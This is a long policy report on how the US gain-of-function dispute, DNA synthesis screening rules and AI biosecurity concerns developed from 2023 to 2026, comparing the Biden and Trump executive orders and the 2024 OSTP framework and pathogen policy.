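# How gain-of-function politics shaped US AI-biosecurity policy, 2023 to 2026

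## Gain-of-function research, DNA screening and AI risk in 2023

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and it includes much ordinary biology. In American politics, the phrase refers more narrowly to experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, usually to learn how it might change in nature. After COVID-19, these experiments became the subject of a national dispute because some politicians and scientists suspected that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. During the same years, officials began to worry that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons.

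At the start of 2023, pathogen research and synthetic DNA sales were still mostly separate subjects with separate histories, and AI had only begun to figure in either. Federal policy later addressed pathogen experiments and synthetic DNA purchases together, as in President Trump's executive order of May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

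### The dispute over pathogen research

The phrase "gain of function" entered public debate in 2011, over two studies of H5N1 bird flu paid for by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) estimates that H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Almost all of them had caught it from birds, and the virus did not spread easily between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could gain that ability, and they produced H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals through the respiratory route.

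Supporters thought health authorities needed this information, because if a virus can adapt to spread among people, governments can watch for the relevant changes and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Critics thought the researchers were creating the danger they hoped to prevent, since the virus might escape or someone might use the published results to recreate it.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel set up in 2004 to advise it on such research, whether the two papers should be published. In March 2012 the NSABB (2012) found that revised versions still raised concerns about misuse, but a majority judged that they did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. Both papers came out that year. The researchers had meanwhile announced a pause in their work. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent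 department, issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 proposals of this type to fund.

In October 2014, after a run of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) imposed a broader halt, pausing federal funding for certain gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects, of which 7 later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a review system that OSTP had recommended that January. Under this system, known as P3CO, a department-level panel weighed the risks and benefits of a proposal before HHS funded any work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". OSTP had addressed its recommendation to federal agencies generally, but only HHS published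 a review process in response.

A second set of rules covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Officials told an NSABB (2022) meeting that the rules applied to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

After COVID-19 emerged, the argument turned to coronavirus research that NIH had funded by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, some of it conducted at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one study, researchers altered a bat coronavirus and found that the result could infect human cells. Critics said that the 2014 pause should have stopped the study and that the 2017 system should have reviewed it. Others replied that the unaltered virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not enhanced transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded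 that neither policy applied. Much of the dispute was therefore about how the policies defined the research they covered, which was a separate question from where the pandemic virus came from.

In early 2023, House Republicans were planning hearings on a possible leak from the Wuhan institute, the Washington Examiner reported in *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The origin of COVID-19 was still unresolved in December 2024, when the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely origin, while the Democratic minority held that both a natural origin and an accident remained plausible.

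The lab-leak dispute does not fully explain the next round of reform, because HHS had asked the NSABB to reassess both sets of rules in January 2020, before the pandemic became an American political issue. COVID-19 delayed the work, and the board reconvened in February 2022 with an updated charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. By the time the board voted to approve its report, on 27 January 2023, its work had become part of the political dispute.

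The NSABB (2023) made 13 recommendations. The most important was to widen the definition of research that needs department-level review. The existing definition required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, which could leave out a virus that spreads very well but kills a small share of those it infects. The board proposed that moderate transmissibility or moderate virulence should be enough, provided the pathogen was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also recommended ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, merging the two sets of rules, and applying equivalent oversight to all such research in the United States, whoever funded it.

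The board advised against extending DURC review to in silico research (research done wholly on a computer) "at this time", but asked the government to keep the question under review.

The report won support from both sides of the scientific argument. Experts who had pressed for months for stronger oversight commended it in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023). A professional body for scientists who would have to follow the rules also commended it, in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023). In Congress the choice seemed starker, with three competing positions.

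Some members of Congress wanted to ban federal funding for gain-of-function research. Their main argument is that, in the worst case, an accident in one laboratory could harm people all over the world who had no say in the experiment. Opponents of the research add that it has not yielded vaccines or drugs, and that safer methods, such as computer modeling, could answer many of the same questions. One 2023 House bill would have barred NIH from conducting or supporting any gain-of-function research. Such a ban is hard to write because a broad definition of the research would cover harmless biology and a narrow one would be easy to work around. A funding ban could also push the research abroad or into private laboratories.

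Others wanted an independent body to decide. HHS both paid for the research and ran the review, and it published little about either. It did not release the panel's assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after referral. A Senate bill in the same Congress would have created a board outside the funding agencies that could vote proposals down.

Defenders of the existing system pointed out that very few projects fell into the disputed category. They argued that more review would take up universities' time and money and might drive the work to countries with looser rules. They also made a scientific argument that is hard to rebut, which is that only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a wild virus could become a pandemic threat, while safer experiments can only suggest it.

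GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, found that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. There was broad consensus that the research carries real risks, but their size is unclear because no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents.

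### How companies screen DNA orders

Controls on synthetic DNA grew out of a different fear, bioterrorism. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order, to develop vaccines, study disease and for much other work. Since some viruses can be rebuilt from their genetic sequence, a person who could not get a dangerous virus from a laboratory might try to buy its genes instead. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before supplying the DNA.

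The process starts when a customer enters a sequence on a company's website and pays for it. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms, looking for a "sequence of concern". HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) defines this as, at minimum, any sequence whose closest match is a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unlisted organism has the same sequence. HHS also wanted companies to add other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as soon as practical.

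The company also confirms the buyer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as a post office box in place of a street address. If the software has flagged the sequence, an employee asks what the material is for and looks for evidence of a real research program: an institutional affiliation, a biosafety officer, publications, a grant number. If the answers are satisfactory, the company fills the order and keeps a record. If doubts remain, HHS asks the company to refuse the order and report it to the FBI.

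Most flagged orders are innocent. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes a 2009 order from a Japanese government laboratory for about 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever. The supplier, Blue Heron, reviewed the order, concluded that it was legitimate (the laboratory was presumably working on a vaccine) and filled it. At that point, Blue Heron's follow-up reviews had never identified a customer with malicious intent. Screening may have deterred bad actors, or there may have been hardly any to deter, and the record doesn't show which. It does show that the burden of screening ordinarily falls on companies and honest scientists.

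Companies began screening DNA orders on their own. In 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. Blue Heron, already uneasy after the anthrax letters of 2001, was among the first firms to check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) suggests that the industry probably took the story as a warning about its reputation. Several firms formed a consortium that summer, partly to harmonize their practices and partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong.

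The NSABB took up the problem the same year, well before the bird-flu dispute, and recommended that the government require companies to screen. An interagency group chose voluntary guidelines instead. Officials feared that binding rules would hamper research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and they thought the technology was changing too fast for formal regulation. In 2009, five large suppliers with more than 80% of the world market for synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol. HHS published its first guidance in October 2010, which was also the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

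The 2010 guidance covered double-stranded DNA, focused on pathogens already under federal control, and was soon outdated. In 2018 Canadian scientists published a synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many had thought too large and complex to synthesize. OSTP opened a review that year but let it lapse, and HHS started again in August 2020 with a request for public comment. Both attempts came under the first Trump administration, which is evidence against treating screening as a Democratic project or a by-product of the lab-leak fight.

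HHS finished the revision in October 2023. The new guidance, still voluntary, covered RNA as well as DNA. It asked companies to screen any sequence at least 200 nucleotides (chemical letters) long and to lower that threshold to 50 within three years. It also asked manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, which let users make DNA or RNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it, to sell the machines only to verified customers and to build in safeguards.

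### Where AI comes in

In October 2022, shortly before the new guidance came out, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, urged OSTP and other officials to address biosecurity risks from AI. Her letter is the earliest item specifically about AI in the chronology of screening policy from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

Two kinds of AI system raise different problems. A chatbot might help a person with little training gather information and plan. The added ability someone gains this way is usually called "uplift". Biological design tools are more specialized. They predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones, and the best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that someone could use such tools to design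 a new toxin or pathogen, or a variant that matches nothing on a prohibited list. They also thought the overall effect of AI on biological risk was still unclear.

Before a sequence designed on a computer can infect anyone, someone has to make it into physical DNA or RNA. They then have to test whether it does what the model predicted, and many designs may fail. This is why people worried about AI took an interest in DNA orders. Far fewer companies make genes than there are ways to use an AI model, so a check at the point of sale can catch a dangerous design without anyone having to control the software that produced it.

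Screening DNA orders has limits. Epstein and colleagues note that some specialists regard ordering DNA as only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. If a chatbot helped someone work with a natural sample, there would be no DNA order to inspect. If someone ordered a sequence made with a design tool, software that compares orders with known pathogens might not recognize it.

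Some critics of gain-of-function experiments named AI modeling among the safer ways to prepare for pandemics. They saw the same tools that worried other biosecurity experts as a reason to stop making dangerous viruses in the laboratory.

### Advice, grant terms and law

American rules on biology differ in whom they bind, and much of the later argument is about that difference. The HHS screening guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

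A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can bind people whether or not they take government money, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A 2004 statute makes it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus without government authorization and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years.

A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. The main example in biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which is based on two 2002 laws. HHS and the Department of Agriculture list especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anyone who holds one must register and comply with security requirements or face fines. In 2023 the program covered 226 institutions and companies. It applies to both public and private laboratories, but covers only the listed pathogens and toxins.

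A funding condition is weaker because it binds only those who accept federal money, and the government enforces it through the grant. The 2014 pause and the 2017 review system were both funding conditions, so they didn't cover a company that paid for the same experiment itself. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in a 2023 study that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. The NSABB's call for oversight regardless of funding was aimed at privately funded research, and covering all of it would take more than new grant terms.

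Funding conditions can still affect work beyond the projects being funded. A university that takes NIH money for work with engineered DNA must follow NIH's safety guidelines even in projects that NIH does not fund. Federally funded scientists also buy so much synthetic DNA that requiring them to use only suppliers that screen would give suppliers a strong commercial reason to screen, as the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, pointed out in 2015. But such a rule would do little to stop a person without a grant from using a supplier that does not screen, as CSET's analysts noted in 2023. They concluded that universal screening would need legislation.

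On 30 October 2023, seventeen days after HHS published its voluntary guidance, President Biden used an executive order on artificial intelligence to start making DNA screening a condition of federal funding. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It appeals to presidents because it is fast, since it needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can withdraw it just as easily.

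## The 2023 AI order and the two policies of 2024

### Biology in the AI order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave biology a prominent place, though it also covered many other subjects, including immigration, consumer protection and fake images. Biden put biotechnology first in his list of AI's "most pressing security risks", ahead of cybersecurity.

Some of the biological provisions dealt with AI models directly. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to require companies to report on their most powerful models. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests. Until the government published testing guidance, companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments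 to develop biological weapons.

The order required companies to report a model if training it used more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological design tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so they would probably have fallen below the general threshold.

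This was only a duty to report, so a company above the threshold could still train and release its model. But the duty applied whether or not the company took federal money, unlike the DNA and pathogen rules that followed in 2024.

Biden asked for advice on whether to go further. He gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions. The Academies were to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including through models trained on biological data, how it could reduce them, and what might go wrong if developers trained models on pathogen data that the government owned or had paid for. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological and other weapons, and to recommend ways of overseeing the models.

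Biden was more willing to act on synthetic DNA. Section 4.4(b) of the order starts from the claim that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA or RNA. It gave the White House science office, OSTP, 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with industry on technical specifications and on ways to check that suppliers met them. DHS would design stress tests for suppliers' screening systems and report on the results every year.

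Section 4.4 contains nothing about gain-of-function experiments or laboratory accidents. Its concern is deliberate misuse.

### What the screening framework required

OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024, two days after the order's deadline. Its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented screening as a targeted way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies" while keeping AI's benefits for biology.

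Scientists and institutions spending federal life-science money could buy synthetic DNA or RNA, or a benchtop synthesizer, only from a supplier that followed the framework. A supplier that ignored it broke no law but stood to lose those customers. OSTP (2024) defined suppliers broadly to include contract research firms, universities' own synthesis facilities and "cloud labs" (automated laboratories that customers operate remotely), as well as ordinary DNA companies. If a reseller was involved, the original supplier had to make sure the reseller's customers went through the same checks. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for a health or national security priority, after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

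OSTP took most of the checks and the initial definition of a "sequence of concern" from guidance HHS had issued the previous October. A supplier's software had to examine every 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, so that a customer couldn't hide part of a dangerous virus inside a longer, harmless sequence.

The rules were due to tighten on 13 October 2026, the end of the three years HHS had allowed for cutting the screening length to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers would then also have to look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous, whether they came in one bulk order or several orders over time. Benchtop synthesizers would have to check a sequence before making it.

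On the same date, the definition of a sequence of concern would widen to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an organism on no control list. OSTP said only that suppliers "should make efforts" to screen for these sequences. One reason for caution is that nobody had an authoritative list of them. Epstein and colleagues quote HHS's admission in 2023 that a complete database might not yet exist. Companies and scientists had told HHS that the lack of a government list was already making screening inconsistent. Publishing such a list would also be risky because it would show attackers which sequences to try, and OSTP told suppliers to protect any databases they built.

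Shorter stretches are also more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance, and a trained person must resolve each false alarm. Because DNA has been getting cheaper, this labor takes up a growing share of what a supplier earns on an order. The three years' notice gave companies time to prepare for the extra work.

When an order contained a sequence of concern, the supplier had to review the buyer and the buyer's institution, as HHS had recommended. The supplier also had to ask whether the buyer meant to pass the material on. Makers of benchtop synthesizers had to vet every buyer and track transfers of their machines. They could sell the special chemicals for a machine only to legitimate users, including people who had bought the machine before the framework existed.

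Suppliers were to report suspicious orders, as HHS had already asked. They were also to keep their screening records for at least three years, including their reasons for approving a customer whose order the software had flagged. Those records could later help investigators find someone who had split an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies.

OSTP revised the framework in September 2024. Suppliers no longer had to verify the legitimacy of customers ordering "exempted sequences", which come from a controlled pathogen but pose no known risk of disease or toxicity. Previously, a dangerous bacterium's genes for ordinary cell functions had triggered the same check as its toxin genes. Epstein and colleagues call the change a significant break with earlier American screening policy and attribute it to feedback from stakeholders. The revision also made clear that suppliers should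 check every customer's identity, whatever the order contained. OSTP postponed the start of the requirement for grantees from late October 2024 to 26 April 2025.

### How the government would know

Suppliers vouched for their own compliance with the framework, and could do so by posting a statement on their website or sending one to the customer and the funding agency. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. In it, the company acknowledges the requirement, "self-attests" that it complies and agrees to update the statement if anything changes. The statement does not describe the company's software or how it checks customers.

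The September revision required someone with authority to answer for the company to sign the attestation and renew it by 1 January each year. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which published a sample form, a supplier also had to promise to tell federally funded customers and agencies within 72 hours if it stopped complying.

Under this arrangement, a careless company could sign the same form as a careful one. A grantee who bought from the careless company would have met the funding condition, and the agency would have had no obvious way to find out that the company was careless. Epstein and colleagues note that the framework did not fully explain how anyone would measure or verify compliance.

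Officials had reasons to start with self-attestation, although they did not argue for it at length in the framework. Biden's order had suggested that suppliers show compliance through attestation. Auditors also had no agreed technical standard to apply. NIST was supposed to develop one and was working on it with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research partnership. OSTP told suppliers to use NIST's standards "where available" and said that it would keep exploring independent audits. Attestation also required no new inspectors. An interagency group had chosen voluntary guidelines after 2007 partly because they avoided a new regulatory apparatus, and the new framework kept that advantage.

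On this reading, self-attestation was a first stage, and whether it was adequate depended on what came next. Epstein and colleagues report that neither NIST's standards nor DHS's stress tests had appeared when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

The framework may still have changed what companies did. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, issued a new version of its screening protocol in September 2024, partly to match OSTP's requirements. The group was already stricter in some respects, since its members kept screening results for eight years. But CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that most suppliers had already committed to screening through the consortium. The funding condition mattered most for the companies that had not made that commitment, whose unverified assurances were also the least reliable.

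### The pathogen policy

On 6 May 2024, a week after publishing the screening framework, OSTP released a new policy on pathogen research that merged the DURC rules and the 2017 review system, as the NSABB had recommended. Universities and agencies had a year to prepare.

The United States Government (2024) divided the research into two categories. Category 1 was a wider version of the old DURC rules. It covered every pathogen and toxin under the Federal Select Agent Program, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups and most of those in the group below, with exceptions including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. It listed nine types of experiment instead of seven, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection. Research fell into Category 1 if it involved a listed agent, was reasonably likely to have one of these results, and could yield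 something that someone could misuse with little or no modification.

Category 2 was closest to the political dispute. It covered experiments expected to produce or use a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", by making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent in humans or better able to evade immunity. It also covered work with eradicated or extinct pathogens, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that people have also called this work "gain of function".

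The government partly adopted the NSABB's proposal that moderate transmissibility or moderate virulence should be enough for a virus to qualify for oversight. Under the 2024 policy, a virus that caused moderate disease could qualify, but only if it was capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" in humans.

Whether an experiment needed review could depend on a researcher's prediction about it, so the government also defined "reasonably anticipated". A result met the definition if experts saw a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, even if they weren't confident it would happen. Results that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

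The review began with the scientist, who assessed the proposal and told the funding agency if it might fall into either category. If the agency was interested in funding the work, a committee at the scientist's institution decided whether the policy applied, weighed the risks against the benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. Category 1 experiments could not begin until the funding agency agreed that the benefits justified the risks and approved the plan.

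A Category 2 proposal also went to a panel in the agency's parent department. The panel needed expertise in security, ethics, law enforcement and public health as well as the science. Among other things, it had to find that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The panel made a recommendation, and a senior official, normally an assistant secretary or higher, decided. If a project unexpectedly moved into either category after it started, the scientist had to stop work and report it.

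The 2024 policy only partly answered the old complaint that HHS was reviewing research it paid for. Members of the department panel could not come from offices that reported directly to the head of the unit that might fund the project, and the panel had to give law enforcement and intelligence agencies a chance to contribute information. But the department funding the research still made the final decision. In some cases there was no higher department to appeal to, and the policy gives the example of the National Science Foundation, which is both the funding agency and the department.

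Officials justified the design as a way to keep oversight proportionate to risk. They wanted to avoid slowing research on vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance, and they expected institutions to share responsibility with the government because risks could emerge at any point in a project. They also allowed for differences in agencies' structures and legal powers. These reasons support involving the people closest to the science, but they explain less well why the funding department should make the final decision. A separate body could also have matched scrutiny to risk, though it would have needed its own staff and, probably, an act of Congress.

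The policy's binding rules did not cover computer-only research. Section 6.2.2, "Research involving In Silico Models and Computational Approaches", appears under the heading "Voluntary Guidance", in a part on research outside the policy's scope. The introduction describes such work as research that might benefit from voluntary risk assessment. The NSABB had given similar advice in 2023.

A federally funded scientist could use AI to design a more transmissible virus without having to submit the design for review under the policy. But building the virus would fall into Category 2 if the scientist could reasonably expect it to have enhanced pandemic potential, whether the design came from a computer or from nature. The policy placed the control at the point where a design becomes a physical organism, and DNA screening was based on the same reasoning.

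### The two policies compared

The framework and the policy came from the same office and used the same lever, federal research money, but they regulated different people.

| | 2024 screening framework | 2024 pathogen policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | The 2023 AI order, building on HHS's screening guidance | The 2022 biodefense strategy and a spending law for 2023 |
| **Main worry** | A buyer who intends harm | An accident, or misuse of legitimate research |
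| **What it controlled** | Purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of benchtop synthesizers | Experiments on pathogens and toxins |
| **Who applied the checks** | Suppliers | Scientists, their institutions and funding agencies |
| **Who checked them** | Nobody independent; OSTP was still exploring audits | The funding agency, with a department panel for Category 2 |
| **Start date** | 26 April 2025 | 6 May 2025 |

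Both 2024 policies relied on the party under scrutiny to make the first report. The pathogen policy then added several layers of review by other people, while the screening framework required only the supplier's signature. The pathogen policy depended much more on scientists being candid about their own work, though, whereas DNA suppliers were checking strangers who might be lying to them.

Neither policy covered a private laboratory that took no federal money and bought its DNA from a supplier that didn't screen orders. If it used AI to redesign a virus, neither policy would require it to assess the design, have its order screened or submit the experiment for review. The select agent regulations would apply if the work involved a listed pathogen, but a new design might not match anything on the list.

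The framework also only partly addressed the AI risk that had prompted it. Its first stage relied on matches with control lists, which an unfamiliar sequence from a design tool might evade. OSTP recognized the problem and planned to review the framework every two years. It said that changes might follow from advances such as better ways of recognizing sequences that are "functionally equivalent" to known threats.

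### Did gain-of-function politics affect DNA screening?

The 2024 pathogen policy is clearly connected to the gain-of-function dispute. The government issued it partly under Section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, in which Congress called for consistent review of the kind of research in dispute, namely federally funded work that might create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treats the policy as the latest stage in the development of gain-of-function rules.

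Politics was only one cause, even for this policy. The policy also cites the National Biodefense Strategy of 2022 and a presidential memorandum on biological threats, and the NSABB's review of the old rules predated the dispute over COVID-19. The dispute probably added urgency and led to an act of Congress that made the subject harder for officials to put off.

The public record shows no comparable influence on the screening framework. OSTP says the framework grew out of the AI order and the HHS guidance, and its main text does not mention gain-of-function research. Epstein and colleagues trace only one substantive change to outside pressure, the exemption for harmless sequences, and it made the rules less strict. Politicians alarmed by laboratory research would probably have pushed for stricter rules.

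The idea of attaching such conditions to federal funding was also much older. In 2006 the NSABB had recommended tying research funding to the use of compliant DNA suppliers. States had also tried similar measures before Biden's order. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required anyone receiving state resources to buy from certified suppliers, but its sponsors withdrew it after opposition from groups including the state's technology industry. In 2022 California passed a law requiring its state university system to adopt purchasing guidance that favored suppliers with safeguards. Epstein and colleagues connect both efforts to the J. Craig Venter Institute's 2015 proposal for funding conditions.

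Concern about AI also explains only part of the framework. Almost all of its technical content came from HHS guidance whose revision had begun before the public was worried about chatbots. The AI order added the binding condition and a deadline. Biosecurity experts had wanted mandatory screening for many years, and the sudden political attention to AI gave them a chance to get part of it.

The two policies of 2024 have one origin in common. The 2022 biodefense strategy that led to the pathogen policy also recommended stronger screening of DNA orders, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a paper that the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience features on its website. The White House wrote that strategy during the pandemic, and COVID-19 probably made officials more willing to act on biological risks of every kind. That influence is broader than the argument over gain-of-function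 research, and it would have existed even if nobody had suspected a laboratory leak.

Official documents give only the reasons that officials chose to publish, so they can't rule out that officials discussed the two subjects together in private. They do show that the subjects had separate mandates and deadlines, and different targets. Once both policies were public, people concerned with laboratory oversight could treat them as parts of one system. In July 2024 a former NIH official cited both in written testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee (Wolinetz, 2024).

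## Trump's May 2025 order on pathogen research and DNA screening

### What survived of the AI order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda canceled by *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration, climate rules and inflation, not AI or biology, so the revocation is weak evidence that anyone in the new administration had considered DNA screening and rejected it.

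AI companies no longer had to report on their most powerful models. The lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data also ended, as did the instruction that made DNA screening a condition of federal research money. The 2024 screening framework was a separate OSTP document, and Trump did not cancel it by name. He told two of his policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. For the next fifteen weeks, no presidential order backed the framework.

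On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 pathogen policy was due to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order is mainly about gain-of-function research, but in one paragraph Trump directed OSTP to rewrite the screening framework and told agencies to make sure that synthetic DNA came from suppliers that followed the new version. The order does not mention AI or restore the reporting duties for AI companies. Of the binding measures on biology in Biden's AI order, Trump revived only the one on DNA purchases.

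### What counts as dangerous research

Most of the order depends on section 8, which defines "dangerous gain-of-function research". The research must concern an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, and must make it more harmful or more transmissible. It must also be capable of "significant societal consequences" and "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent or toxin more harmful;
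- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a human population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent or toxin that has been extinct or eradicated.

The Congressional Research Service noted that these outcomes resemble the older lists for dual-use research. Those lists go back to a 2004 National Research Council report, whose seven categories of experiment became known as the "Seven Deadly Sins", according to *Statement for the Record* (Parker, 2024). Parker, the biodefense expert who reportedly led the drafting of Trump's order, gave this testimony to a Senate committee.

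Unlike the 2024 policy, Trump's definition has no list of pathogens and no test of how far an organism could spread. Only the phrase "significant societal consequences" separates dangerous work from ordinary microbiology, and the order does not define it. A study of how a bacterium becomes resistant to a veterinary drug might fall inside or outside the definition, depending on how an official interprets the phrase.

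The 2024 policy had also excluded results that were possible but highly unlikely. The order's "seek or achieve" wording covers an improbable result if the scientist is trying for it, and an unexpected one once it happens. The definition does not distinguish laboratory experiments from computer-based design work, an issue OSTP took up in the July 2026 research policy.

### Funding limits and penalties

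Section 3 treats foreign and American research differently. OSTP had to issue guidance for agencies to immediately end funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern". The order names only China as an example, and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, adds Iran. The funding ban also covered such research in countries whose oversight did not meet American standards. In both groups of countries, it extended to other life-science research that an agency head considered a threat.

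Parker told the Senate that the guidance accompanying the 2024 policy already ruled out funding for Category 1 and Category 2 research in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Trump accused the Biden administration of having "actively approved" life-science funding in China and did not mention that restriction. The ban in his order was broader because it could also apply to countries not listed as adversaries.

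Section 3(b) called for suspending federally funded work inside the United States at least until OSTP finished a new policy. Agencies again needed OSTP guidance to know how to act. An agency head could make an exception but had to report it to OSTP for review. An earlier draft reportedly contained an immediate ban on federal funding (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). In April, an anonymous source had described a still broader plan to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, whose story BizPac Review ran as *Trump's broad ban on risky gain of function research nears completion* (2025). The source said officials had not yet decided whether violators should face criminal penalties.

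Section 4(a) gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 pathogen policy. The new version had to strengthen "top-down independent oversight", add audits and enforcement, define clearly which research it covered, and keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. Under section 6, federally funded institutions would report their dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded projects as far as the law allowed, and the public would be able to see which projects the government had stopped.

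Section 5 dealt with research that had no federal funding, little of which earlier policies had covered. According to Parker, the 2014 dual-use rules applied to privately funded projects only at institutions that also took federal money, and the 2024 policy only asked those institutions to attest that they used the same controls for such projects. Trump gave OSTP 180 days to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research outside federal funding, and to bring DNA screening to buyers who had no grants. If this required new legal powers, OSTP had to draft a legislative proposal for the president within the same 180 days. The order set no date for sending the proposal to Congress.

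Section 7 set out the penalties as terms of every life-science grant and contract. Recipients would have to agree that following the order was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law under which a false statement about a material condition can lead to triple damages. Recipients would also have to certify that they took no part in noncompliant research abroad. A violation by one researcher could count against the whole institution, which might immediately lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

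The 2024 policy had penalties too, including loss of current and future funding, but Parker doubted they would deter anyone because agencies had hesitated to use them in the past. Trump's main additions were the link to fraud law and the five-year exclusion period. The Daily Caller News Foundation pointed out that five years is only half the longest exclusion HHS can impose.

### The screening clause compared with Biden's

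The clause on DNA screening, section 4(b), gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. Much of the clause came from the AI order that Trump had revoked. Biden's order, archived on GovInfo, directed OSTP to encourage suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Trump's order repeated that phrase and kept the rule that federal research money should go only to suppliers that complied.

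| | 2023 AI order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason for screening** | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, which AI could substantially increase | Misuse, with no mention of AI, in an order about dangerous research |
| **How suppliers show compliance** | For example, by attestation | Not specified |
| **Technical standards** | NIST to develop them with industry | No provision |
| **Stress tests of screening systems** | DHS to design them and report every year | No provision |
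| **Penalties** | None stated | The funding terms in section 7 |
| **Buyers without federal money** | No provision | A strategy within 180 days |

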